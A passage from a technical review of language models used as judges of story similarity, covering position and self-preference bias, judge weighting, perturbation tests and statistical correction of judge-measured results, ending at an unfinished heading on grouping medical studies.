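A judge can produce a circle like this even if it assesses each aspect perfectly. Suppose the candidates rank A, B, C on theme, B, C, A on course of action, and C, A, B on outcome. A judge that decides by a majority of the three aspects will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Prompts that ask for a verdict on each aspect and take the majority avoid ties between two candidates, but they can produce circles among three.

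Another check uses each of three texts as the reference in turn. If X is closer to Y than to Z, and Y is closer to Z than to X, then Z can't be closer to X than to Y, as long as similarity is the same in both directions. A judge that guesses at random will break this rule a quarter of the time. The check needs no human labels, but it can only reveal contradictions, so a judge that always picks the text sharing more words with the reference will pass it.

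When judges choose the better of two texts, the frequency of circles depends on how researchers treat ties. Brocai and Becker counted a pair as tied when the judge reversed its choice after a swap, and none of their judges then produced a measurable share of true circles. A milder pattern, in which A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C, appeared in 4% to 29% of all sets of three texts.

Position bias would cause this. If a deterministic judge's bias has a strength of 1, and A leads B by 0.7 and B leads C by 0.7, swapping the order of the texts will reverse the judge's choice in both pairs. It will not reverse the choice between A and C, because A leads C by 1.4. The share of non-transitive sets correlated with order inconsistency at 0.93, and Brocai and Becker conclude that the two largely measure the same indecision.

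Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, did find circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A). They had eight open-weight judges with 3 to 9 billion parameters compare summaries and chatbot replies, and counted any probability above 50% as a preference, so near-ties could form circles. When the judges compared how engaging replies were, the average rate of circles was 44%. This looks too high, because with six replies per conversation, at most 8 of the 20 possible sets of three can be circular (40%), and guessing gives 25%. A rate of 44% is possible only if the count treats the two orders of a pair as separate preferences, in which case it also includes position bias.

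### Giving better judges more weight

A simple majority vote gives every judge the same weight. If researchers knew each judge's accuracy and the errors were independent, the best weight for a judge would be the natural logarithm of its odds of being right. A judge that is right 80% of the time would get a weight of 1.39 and one that is right 60% of the time would get 0.41, so the better judge would outvote three of the weaker ones.

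Nobody knows those accuracies without human labels, but the choices alone are enough to estimate something similar. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, give each judge its own sensitivity in the paired-comparison model but use the same item scores for every judge. They then find the scores and sensitivities that together best explain all the choices. A judge whose choices fit the common ranking gets a high sensitivity, so its choices count for more, while one whose choices look random gets a sensitivity near zero. Qian and colleagues use almost the same statistical model but fit it to the judges' probabilities instead of their choices. In both papers, the judges choose by quality.

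Xu and colleagues tested the method on a panel of six weaker judges and two stronger ones. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but this comparison favours their method because the reference ranking came from the same weighted model, fitted to more data. In a fairer test, against human votes on 20 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the rank correlation from 0.970 to 0.996. They note that only the weighted ranking puts GPT-4 first, but its lead over the runner-up, 0.728 to 0.725, is far smaller than the margins of error.

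One judge in the mixed panel, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, had a sensitivity of 0.05, while the best had 3.5. In the OSCAR study, the same model picked the first of two identical answers more than 99% of the time. The statistical model has no term for position, so a low sensitivity could mean either that a judge detects no difference between the texts or that its position bias outweighs the difference. Qian and colleagues partly avoid this problem by first averaging each judge's probabilities over the two orders.

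In their study, weighting the judges made little difference. On article summaries, the rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 when all eight judges counted equally and 0.505 with weights. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504, and on coherence it did better (0.61 to 0.62) than the weighted panel (0.57). A panel may still be safer for someone who doesn't know which judge is best. The estimated weights were a fair guide to the judges' accuracy (correlation 0.72), though this is based on only eight judges.

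The method would need some adjustment for similarity choices. In a ranking, each item appears in many comparisons, which help to estimate its score. Most SemEval triplets have their own reference and candidates, so a program would have to estimate each triplet's similarity gap from a handful of votes. It could still estimate each judge's sensitivity from all the triplets together, and a few hundred triplets might be enough for that.

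A more basic problem is that these methods give more weight to judges that agree with one another. Xu and colleagues assume that the judges' errors are independent once the scores are fixed, but the persona study found that errors on similarity choices are far from independent. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, the weighted result may keep that bias. Suppose five judges compare stories by shared words and two by plot. The five would agree on nearly every triplet, including the first purse triplet, where they would all wrongly pick the ring story. The program would give them the highest weights, and only labels from people would reveal the mistake.

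## Tests that alter the texts

An accuracy figure shows how often a judge is wrong but not why. To find out, researchers change one feature of a text and check whether the judge's answer changes too. Some edits, such as giving Brian a different name, shouldn't affect the judge's choice under the SemEval guidelines. Other edits should matter, such as the new ending in which Karen returns the ring.

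Many judges sample their answers, so a fair test compares how often choices change after an edit with how often they change when the judge is given the same triplet twice. Like position bias, a misleading word will reverse more choices on close triplets than on easy ones.

### One altered sentence

Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, measured how judges' similarity scores respond to a single altered sentence. They took a sentence from the middle of a Wikipedia article and changed it in one of three ways:

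- inserting "not", as in "Caesar was not a Roman general"
- swapping "and" and "or"
- replacing a name, place or date with another from the same article

The researchers put up to nine sentences before the altered sentence and up to nine after it, using sentences from either the same article or an unrelated one. The judge then scored how similar the altered text was to the unaltered version, from 0 to 100. The revised version of the study covers seven judges: GPT-4o, three GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.7 Flash and the open-weight Gemma 4. Each scored at least 100 documents for every combination of alteration, position and surroundings.

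All seven judges gave the lowest average scores to texts with an added "not" and the highest to those with "and" and "or" swapped, but the gap varied widely. With the original surrounding text, the two averages were 37 points apart for GPT-4o, 15 for Gemma and 5 or 6 for the GPT-5.6 models. When the text was a single sentence, the average score for a sentence paired with its negation ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol). The study has no human scores, so it can't show which judge is closest to people's views. A judge that reacted to the word "not", whatever the sentence meant, could produce the same ranking.

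The location of the altered sentence mainly affected the scores of two judges. GPT-4o scored texts up to 5.3 points lower when the change was in the first half rather than the second, and Gemma up to 6.0 points lower. For the other judges, the difference was at most about one point when the altered sentence kept its original surroundings.

Unrelated surrounding text raised the average score in 19 of the 21 combinations of judge and alteration, by as much as 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related sentences can contradict the altered one. For example, the claim that O'Hare is *not* busier than Midway conflicts with an article that describes O'Hare as a major airline hub, but not with an article about a film.

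Gemma alone was also tested with three other prompts. Removing the original prompt's descriptions of what each quarter of the scale means raised the average score for texts with an added "not" from 81 to 91 and reduced the extra penalty for early changes from 6.0 points to 0.9. A prompt adapted from a standard scale for sentence similarity lowered the average to 64. The ranking of the three alterations stayed the same under both of these prompts.

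The last prompt had Gemma list the facts in each document, and a program then measured how much the two lists overlapped. This method worked badly, though it sounds more objective. Documents compared with themselves scored only 58 on average, because Gemma often worded the same facts differently the second time. Under the other prompts, more than 99% of these comparisons scored 100.

### From scores to choices

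Aksoy and colleagues had judges score one pair of texts at a time, so their results don't directly show how often a judge would choose the wrong candidate. Many of the differences between judges would not affect a choice. For texts of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated sentence, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99% of pairs at 90 or higher, while GPT-4o scored only 16% that high. This difference matters much less for choosing the higher-scoring candidate than for using a score of 90 as the cutoff for duplicates.

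The penalty for early changes could affect which candidate a judge chooses. If two candidates contain equally serious changes, GPT-4o and Gemma would tend to score the one changed near the end higher than the one changed near the start.

Random variation in the scores is probably a bigger problem. The judges scored some pairs of single sentences twice. Depending on the judge, the two scores were identical for 19% to 70% of pairs, and the average difference was between 2.5 and 10.8 points. Suppose a judge scores two candidates separately and their long-run average scores are 5 points apart. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the most repeatable judge would put them in the right order about 94% of the time and the least repeatable about 64%. These percentages are this report's own calculations, and longer texts may get steadier scores. Asking the judge directly which candidate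 is closer to the reference avoids comparing two noisy scores, though the choice can be noisy too.

The method in *Semantic-KG* (Wei, Morrell and colleagues, 2025) could supply triplets for testing judges' choices directly. It starts with a knowledge graph, a database of facts such as "benidipine increases the effect of bradycardia". A program removes or replaces some of the facts, and a language model writes texts from the original and altered versions. In a check of 100 texts, 99 matched their facts, but two annotators agreed that only 75 read naturally.

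Wei and colleagues pair the texts and have a judge label each pair as similar or not. No method they tested was consistently best, and performance depended on the subject and the kind of change. Each graph yields at least two texts with the same facts and one with altered facts, which together would make a triplet with a known answer, in which one candidate rewords the reference and the other changes its facts.

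### When the wrong candidate looks more alike

Shared wording misleads a judge only if the researcher's definition of similarity excludes it. In *AI University* (2025), which describes a teaching assistant for engineering students, the judge chooses which of two answers is closer to a professor's. The prompt tells it to look for the same terms, order of ideas and examples, so a judge that relies on wording there is working as intended.

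For stories, researchers usually want the opposite. *ARN* (Sourati, Ilievski and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,096 triplets in which the right candidate illustrates the same proverb as the reference story. It varies whether each candidate also shares surface features with the reference, such as characters, location or actions. The table gives accuracy for an embedding model (SBERT), GPT-4 and people.

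| Right story shares surface features | Wrong story shares surface features | Embeddings | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 84.3% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 71.5% | 92.5% | 97.2% |
| No | No | 12.6% | 57.1% | 96.8% |
| No | Yes | 1.0% | 29.1% | 91.4% |

GPT-4 scored 29.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so surface features misled it. The third row is probably not a neutral test either. If both candidates were equally unlike the reference on the surface, the embeddings should have scored about 50%, but the wrong story's embedding was nearly always closer to the reference's.

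Sourati and colleagues asked the models to find the best analogy, but got similar results when they asked for the most similar story. Their definition of similarity matters more than this difference in wording. They count characters' actions as a surface feature, and wrong candidates with matching actions misled GPT-4 the most. The SemEval guidelines treat the course of action as part of what makes stories similar, so some of GPT-4's errors might be right answers under those guidelines. The human figures come from two research assistants who had instructions for this task and answered 120 triplets.

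Other models from GPT-4's time also did poorly. *StoryAnalogy* (2023) asked models to choose among four candidates, including a wrong one with nouns similar to those in the reference story. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 was right 37.1% of the time, compared with 85.7% for people and 25% for guessing.

Newer models do much better. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) used a cleaned version of the ARN stories and had judges score 20 candidates for each reference story. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored the right candidate above a wrong one in 89% of pairs. They don't report accuracy separately for wrong candidates that share surface features. But if the four kinds of pair in the table were equally common, even a judge that made all its errors on the hardest kind would get about 56% of those pairs right, almost double GPT-4's figure. The two studies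 used different prompts, and the ARN stories had been public for more than two years, so newer models may have seen them in training.

McGovern and colleagues say they moved to 20 candidates because standard triplets had proved trivially easy in preliminary tests. Standard triplets can't be that easy for every model, because Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters were right on 49% and 45% of pairs in the main experiment. Shared words also mislead simpler methods on the SemEval triplets. In an example from Kudelya and colleagues, the word "zombie" leads embeddings to choose the wrong story, while the right one is about an outcast office worker who takes drastic action.

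### Rewording the right story

Comparing different triplets doesn't show whether the wording or something else about them causes the errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) isolates the wording better by rewriting the right story and leaving the reference and the wrong story unchanged. In the 18 original triplets, which psychologists published in 1993, the right story often matches the reference sentence by sentence. The rewritten stories keep the plot but not the parallel sentences.

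After the texts were rewritten, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. People gave 720 answers to each version, so their drop is unlikely to be chance. GPT-4 gave only 36 to each, so its drop of five answers could be chance. In the published example, the rewriting also shortened a story from six sentences to three, so length may have contributed to the drops.

In *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy on the same 18 original triplets. In each triplet, both candidates contain much the same events, but only one has the same causes as the reference. In the reference story, a teacher sets fire to the principal's office because the principal refused her a raise. In the right candidate, a sailor blows up his captain's cabin after being refused leave. In the wrong candidate, the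 sailor blows up the cabin out of impatience and is refused leave only afterwards.

As a remedy, the model first writes hints about how the stories compare, then answers the question with those hints in the prompt. Each model answered every triplet 100 times with each prompt.

| Judge | Plain prompt | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
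| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |

The hints helped every judge, and the two larger models did better with them than people had (84.7%). However, the published template for writing hints puts the right story first, so position bias could have tilted the hints towards the right answer unless the researchers also swapped the order at that step. On whole stories with the plain prompt, Llama 3.1 scored 20 points higher with 70 billion parameters than with 8 billion, although 18 triplets are too few to say how far that would hold for others.

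Other remedies help on some triplets and hurt on others. Sourati and colleagues showed models worked examples that first state each story's proverb. These examples raised the GPT models' accuracy by up to 30 points when the right story had little surface similarity to the reference, but lowered it when the right story looked similar. A researcher who doesn't know how common each kind of triplet is can't tell whether the examples will help overall.

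Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, had small models replace the events in ARN stories with general descriptions. For example, "Johnny had too many projects" became "tasks workload". A program then matched the descriptions across stories. This raised accuracy from 24% to 47% with Qwen3 8B, and from 20% to 46% with Llama 3.1 8B, when the right story had little surface similarity to the reference. The descriptions removed most of the bias towards the wrong story, but the method still did no better than guessing in these cases.

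### Length and formatting

In the recent experiments on length and formatting described here, judges choose between texts on quality or score their quality. *BabelJudge* (2026) includes a probe that lengthens an answer by repeating some of its sentences. The repetition makes the answer worse, so a judge that picks the longer version is rewarding length. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) keeps the facts of an answer fixed and changes its length, tone or attributed source. Some of these edits only add information around the answer. For edits that reword the answer, people checked that its quality seemed the same.

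In *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026), five judges compared plain prose with text in markdown, a simple code for headings, bold type and lists. (Shi and colleagues' study of position bias is a different paper with the same main title.) Four of the judges chose the markdown version between 73% and 97% of the time. Two people, shown 30 pairs, chose it 57% of the time. That figure has a margin of error of at least 12 points, so a judge at 97% clearly differs from people, but one at 73% might not differ much.

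The study's length test has a different weakness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the padding in the longer answers, so a judge may reject them because of the padding rather than their length. The study therefore also includes pairs in which one answer is a shortened version of the other.

A judge that tends to pick long or neatly formatted answers may not do so when asked which text is closer to a reference. It might favour whichever candidate matches the reference's length and layout. Nam and colleagues' test of formal rewriting did concern similarity, but it measured scores for a single pair of comments. The BabelJudge probe would be easy to adapt by repeating sentences in the less similar candidate. This adds no new content, so under the SemEval guidelines it should not change any choices. If the judge then picks that candidate more often than before, length is influencing it.

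Researchers can also remove some of these differences before judging. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* uses only human stories of 200 to 300 words to prevent length bias, though it doesn't measure how much this helps. Stripping markdown from all three texts is just as simple.

### Do judges favour their own writing?

Self-preference became a prominent concern in 2024, when Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own summaries and scored them higher than summaries that people considered equally good. When they trained models to recognise their own writing better, the models also favoured it more.

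A judge may score its own texts higher because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges gave their own work significantly higher raw average scores than other models' work: Kimi K2.6 (by 1.09 points), GPT-5.5 (0.86) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.51). Grok 4.3 and one Qwen model scored their own work significantly lower, by 0.67 and 0.90 points. The study reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared once it controlled for quality and other confounding factors. As the title indicates, labels that say who wrote a text can bias judges in either direction, so it is safer to leave them out of the prompt.

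Researchers have proposed two ways to separate self-preference from answer quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts a trusted "gold" score from the score a judge gives its own answer, so that good answers don't count as evidence of bias. It also reports that the style of the answers and the data used in the judge's later training can reduce self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) takes questions the judge itself answered wrongly, and compares how often the judge favours its own answer with how often it favours a wrong answer from a similarly capable model. If those rates were 40% and 35%, only 5 percentage points would be self-preference, and the other 35 would reflect the difficulty of the questions.

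One common explanation is that judges favour text familiar to them. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts a text, so familiar text has low perplexity. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), the judges gave higher quality scores to stories by reasoning models, even though those stories had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs under Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. Familiarity therefore can't explain that preference, although it might explain others.

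### Telling self-preference from real resemblance

A judge of similarity would show self-preference if it picked the candidate it wrote more often than that candidate's closeness to the reference justifies. This is hard to detect when the judge also wrote the reference, because stories by the same model tend to resemble each other and its candidate may really be closer.

It helps to start with reference texts by people. Suppose 400 people have each written a story from a prompt, and that GPT and Claude each write a story of the same length from the same prompt. The human story is the reference text and the two model-written stories are the candidates. People, GPT, Claude and Gemini then choose the closer candidate, with no authors' names and with each triplet shown in both orders. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

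| Who chooses | Picks GPT's story |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Gemini | 57% |
| GPT | 68% |
| Claude | 52% |

GPT picks its own story as closer to the reference 68% of the time. People pick that story 55% of the time, so GPT's choices probably reflect some real resemblance. Part of the 13-point difference could come from a preference that all language models share, so the design also uses Gemini, which wrote neither story, as a judge. GPT picks its own story 11 points more often than Gemini does. The difference between GPT and Claude is 16 points, which would overstate GPT's bias if Claude also favours its own story.

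GPT could still judge similarity in an unusual way that happens to favor its own stories. To check, researchers can keep the reference texts the same and have GPT compare stories by other models. If it also picks Claude's stories over Gemini's much more often than people do, its choices differ from people's even when its own work isn't involved. Researchers can also have an unrelated model reword both candidates without changing the plots. If GPT then stops picking its own stories more often than people do, it was responding to the wording. If the difference remains, the cause is more likely to be the content.

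The model of judge errors needs one more term to describe this bias. Let $g$ be the scaled gap in favour of the judge's own candidate, $b$ the effect of that candidate's position, and $h$ the judge's preference for its own writing:

$$P(\text{judge picks its own candidate}) = \sigma(g + b + h)$$

With $h = 1$ and no position bias, a judge wrongly picks its own candidate 62% of the time when the other is closer by a scaled gap of 0.5, compared with 38% at $h = 0$. When the gap is 3, it does so 12% of the time instead of 5%. A test should therefore include plenty of close triplets.

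Comparing GPT and Gemini also requires enough triplets. If the two models choose differently on 30% of them, McNemar's test needs about 190 triplets for an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference, and about 940 for a 5-point difference.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* has much of the material for such a test, with stories by people and ten models written from the same prompts. Its GPT-5 judge agreed with people on 81% of the 100 triplets that both judged. None of the stories in those triplets came from a GPT model, so this figure can't show whether GPT-5 favours stories by GPT models.

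## Studies that rely on a similarity judge

When a study relies on a similarity judge, the judge's errors carry over into the findings. The fullest published example for similarity choices is *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, from June 2026. Thennal D K and Hans Ole Hatzel (the lead author of the SemEval-2026 task paper) studied whether stories by language models are more alike than stories by people. They relied mainly on automated methods because their largest comparison has 53,240 triplets. At the $1.30 they paid for each human judgment, judging every triplet once would have cost about $69,000.

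### Are models' stories all alike?

The human stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post story ideas and others write the stories. The researchers chose 44 prompts with two human stories each, posted within 15 minutes of each other so that the second writer was unlikely to have borrowed from the first. Each of ten models then wrote two stories per prompt. Four of the models are large (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three have about 30 billion parameters, and three are versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 from successive stages of its training.

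All three stories in a triplet answer the same prompt. The study reports how often each source (one of the models, or people) wins when a given source wrote the reference story. Every triplet has one winner and every pair of sources appears equally often, so the win rates for each reference source average 50%. If the sources were all alike, each rate would be close to 50%.

The researchers collected choices in three ways:

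- GPT-5 judged the triplet directly.
- GPT-5 summarised each story's theme, course of action and outcome, and an embedding model from Google compared the summaries.
- A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on GPT-5's choices, picked the closer story.

The study used the embedding method for the full set. When a model had written the reference story, human candidates were rated closer to it 9% to 17% of the time, depending on the model. For most of the larger models, a second story by the same model was rated closer 80% to 90% of the time. When a person had written the reference, the other person's story was rated closer only 31% of the time.

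In three smaller comparisons with a human story as the reference, GPT-5 picked the other human story over the model's 7% of the time for the four large models, 22% for the mid-sized ones and 50% for the OLMo versions. The researchers conclude that with more scale and later training, models converge on a generic story that is close to individual human stories but lacks the variety among them. Asking each model to make its story as different as possible from earlier ones did little to help. A higher temperature made a clear difference only for the earliest OLMo version.

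### Agreement depends on the kind of triplet

Two people, one in India and one in Nigeria, judged each of 100 triplets. The table shows how often they agreed with each other and how often each automated method agreed with them on average.

| Reference by | Candidates by | Triplets | The two people | GPT-5 | Embeddings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Another person, a model | 11 | 100% | 82% | 82% | 73% |
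| Person | Two different models | 11 | 73% | 68% | 50% | 50% |
| Model | Same model, a person | 7 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model | Another model, a person | 28 | 89% | 91% | 88% | 91% |
| Model | Same model, another model | 18 | 89% | 83% | 89% | 83% |
| Model | Two other models | 25 | 76% | 68% | 80% | 64% |
| All | | 100 | 86% | 81% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5's agreement with people ranged from 68% to 100% across the rows, but the individual figures are imprecise. The 100% rests on seven triplets, and a judge that is right only 65% of the time would get all seven right about one time in 20. Larger groups show the variation more reliably. On the 36 triplets whose candidates came from two models that had not written the reference, GPT-5 agreed with people 68% of the time, compared with 88% on the other 64. People also agreed with each other less on those 36 (75% against 92%), probably because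 two typical model stories differ little in how close they are to the reference.

The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of triplets. The researchers deliberately included extra human stories in their sample. Triplets with stories by three different models make up 25% of the sample but about 60% of the full set. With the full set's mix, GPT-5's overall agreement would be about 75% instead of 81%. The embedding method's would barely change. (These figures are calculated here from the published rates.)

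When the two people disagreed, a method could match only one of them, so the highest possible average was 93%. GPT-5's average of 81% means it matched both people on 74 of the 86 triplets where they agreed (86%).

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in the instructions. The guidelines told people to ignore writing style and concrete setting, as the SemEval guidelines do, but GPT-5's prompt asked it to name a winner on setting, tone and style before giving its overall verdict. If models share a style, their stories could seem more alike to GPT-5 than to people. This problem affects the embedding method less, because the summaries leave out most of the style, and that method gave the same main result. But the three methods aren't independent, because GPT-5 also wrote the summaries and labeled the small model's training data. GPT-5 also judged stories by GPT-5.2, a closely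 related model, so self-preference is possible.

### Conclusions that don't need the judge

The human judges' answers alone support the main conclusion. When a model had written the reference and a person had written one of the candidates, the judges picked the model's story in 65 of 70 judgments. They also picked a second story by the same model over another model's story in 32 of 36 judgments.

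The claim that human stories are closer to models' stories than to one another has much less support. People picked the model's story as closer in 8 of the 11 triplets that test this, and choosing at random would give 8 or more 11% of the time.

The conclusions about model size, later training and ways to increase variety depend on the automated choices. The human-labelled sample covers only six of the ten models and includes no stories from the tests of different prompts and temperatures.

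### Keeping only the confident answers

GPT-5 also rated its confidence in each choice from 1 to 5. It gave a 5 on 69 of the 100 triplets, and on those it agreed with people 92.8% of the time. On the other 31, its agreement works out to 55%, barely better than guessing.

Self-reported confidence is not always this informative. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the difficulty of items they had classified. The rank correlations between these ratings and the models' errors were only 0.18 to 0.31, and one model rated all 250 items at the two easiest levels.

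For the three smaller comparisons, the story researchers kept only the triplets on which GPT-5 gave a 5. This removes many wrong answers, but it also changes which triplets are counted. Suppose 100 triplets each compare a model's story with a human one. In 70 of them one candidate is clearly closer, and in 63 of those it is the model's story. The other 30 are close calls, and the model's story is closer in 15. The model's story is then closer in 78% of all the triplets but in 90% of the clear ones. If the filter keeps only the clear ones, the result would be 90% even with a judge that made no mistakes.

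The filter also changes how much each rival counts towards a source's win rate. Rivals normally count equally, but if GPT-5 is more often confident when one candidate is human, a model's filtered win rate will depend more on its easy wins over human stories. The researchers acknowledge that the filter probably favours easier triplets, and they found the same trends without it. The exact percentages, such as the 7% for human stories against the four large models, apply only to triplets that GPT-5 judged confidently.

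### Correcting a measured share

Instead of discarding uncertain answers, researchers can keep them all and correct the total. Suppose a judge picks the model's story over the human one in 70% of triplets. People label a sample of the triplets, which gives two rates: $q_1$, how often the judge is right when the model's story really is closer, and $q_0$, how often it is right when the human story is. If the true share is $\theta$, the judge's measured share $p$ will on average be

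$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

If a judge picks the model's story as closer to the reference in 70% of triplets, the true share may be different because the judge makes errors. If it is right in 85% of the triplets where the model's story is closer and in 80% of those where it isn't, the corrected share is (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20) = 0.50/0.65, or about 77%. In 1,000 triplets, the model's story would then be closer in about 769. The judge would pick it in 654 of those and wrongly pick it in 46 of the other 231, for a total of 700, which matches the observed 70%.

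Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It uses the same algebra as the earlier correction for wrong SemEval labels, but allows the judge to have a different error rate in each direction. Lee and colleagues also show whether the errors raise or lower the result. The judge in this example understates true shares above 57% and overstates those below it.

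Correcting the story study's results with a single overall error rate gives impossible values. The embedding method agreed with people 82% of the time. If it were wrong 18% of the time in both directions on every kind of triplet, it would pick the human candidate at least 18% of the time, even if that candidate were never closer. With model-written references, it picked the human candidate only 9% to 17% of the time, so the corrected share would be negative for all ten models.

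The method must make fewer errors on these triplets. In the human-labelled sample, it matched 30 of the 32 answers on which both people agreed. If it errs at that rate in both directions, correcting for the errors changes the range from 9% to 17% to roughly 3% to 12%. The corrected range is still uncertain because people so rarely judged the human story closer that the sample has almost no cases for estimating how often the method misses one.

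*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with job advertisements that a language model labelled as remote or not. A simple random sample contains almost none of the remote jobs that the model missed, so the paper recommends sampling separately from the advertisements it labelled remote and those it didn't. When the measured share is near zero, false positives matter most. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views on a platform involve forbidden content, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the apparent violations false.

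### How uncertain is the corrected figure?

A corrected figure has a wider margin of error because the judge's error rates are also estimates. In the example above, people label a random 100 of the 4,400 triplets. The table gives the approximate 95% margins for this example, calculated here as if the triplets were independent.

| Method | Estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's choices, uncorrected | 70% | 1.4 points |
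| Judge's choices, corrected with the formula above | 77% | 11 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 77% | 8 points |
| Human labels combined with the judge's choices | 76% | 7 points |

The uncorrected figure looks the most precise but is wrong by 7 points. The formula does worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues derive that, for a judge that is equally accurate in both directions, the formula does better only if accuracy is above about 85%, even with an unlimited supply of the judge's choices. None of the seven judges they tested on quality choices from Chatbot Arena was good enough, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer.

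The last row uses prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat\theta = \text{human share in sample} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's share in full set} - \text{judge's share in sample})$$

Suppose people pick the model's story in 77% of the sample, while the judge picks it in 72% of the sample and 70% of the full set. The sample seems to contain slightly too many triplets that favor the model's story, so the estimate should come down a little. The weight $\lambda$ is larger for judges that track people's choices more closely. Here it is about 0.55, which lowers the estimate to 76%.

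*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) provides software that applies this method and requires at least 15 human labels. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo considers a judge worth using if its squared correlation with people is at least 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The judge in the example falls between these thresholds, at 0.36. Arawjo also warns that good agreement with people does not justify running significance tests on a judge's uncorrected scores. In simulations with numerical scores, the risk of a false finding was highest at the level of agreement that researchers usually call "almost perfect".

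Corrections can also hide real effects. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of text labelling in general, corrections reduced false findings but raised the rate of missed or reversed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with pooling human and model labels.

Comparing two groups is even riskier if the judge is more accurate on one of them. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), judges marked answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw marks put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put it 33 points behind, with a margin of error that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by too much (14.9 points).

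A sound correction for the story study would need a separate human-labelled sample for each of the six kinds of triplet. Two judgments on each of 100 triplets per kind would have cost about $1,560 at the rate the researchers paid. Comparing groups of models would require more labels.

### Similarity choices as training data

Some researchers train another system on a judge's choices and test only that system, as Zhao and colleagues did with LMAR (its prompt appears earlier). They report no human check of the triplet labels, but they measured how often the right passage was among the first five search results. With their smallest embedding model, this share rose from 69% to 74% on WikiQA (general questions), from 52% to 71% on TechQA (technical support) and from 84% to 95% on PubMedQA (medicine).

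These gains are only indirect evidence about the judge, because LMAR also trains on questions that a language model writes about the passages. A version without the triplet training or the grouping of related passages still reached 71%, 68% and 87%. On TechQA, the triplets and the grouping together added only 3 of the 19 points.

The choice of triplets also matters. *ClusterLLM* (2023), an early system that used a judge's similarity choices to group texts, compared random triplets with triplets selected because they were hard for an embedding model. On random triplets, the judge's advantage over embeddings was much smaller, and training on its choices could make the groups worse.

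Researchers have checked model-made labels more carefully for a related task, deciding whether a passage is relevant to a search query. In *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters agreed with the majority of seven people on 91.3% of 150 pairs when the labels were "relevant" and "not relevant". Agreement fell to 68.7% when the labels also separated irrelevant passages into near misses and obviously irrelevant ones. Most of the disagreements were about that split, which resembles a similarity judgment more than the simple label does because it depends on how close a passage is.

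Agreement was lower on a harder sample in *ARHN* (2026), where Qwen3 models looked for relevant passages that a search dataset had wrongly marked as irrelevant. On 500 pairs, kappa with human labels was 0.31 for the model with 8 billion parameters, 0.34 for the one with 14 billion and 0.37 for the one with 32 billion.

### Grouping medical studies

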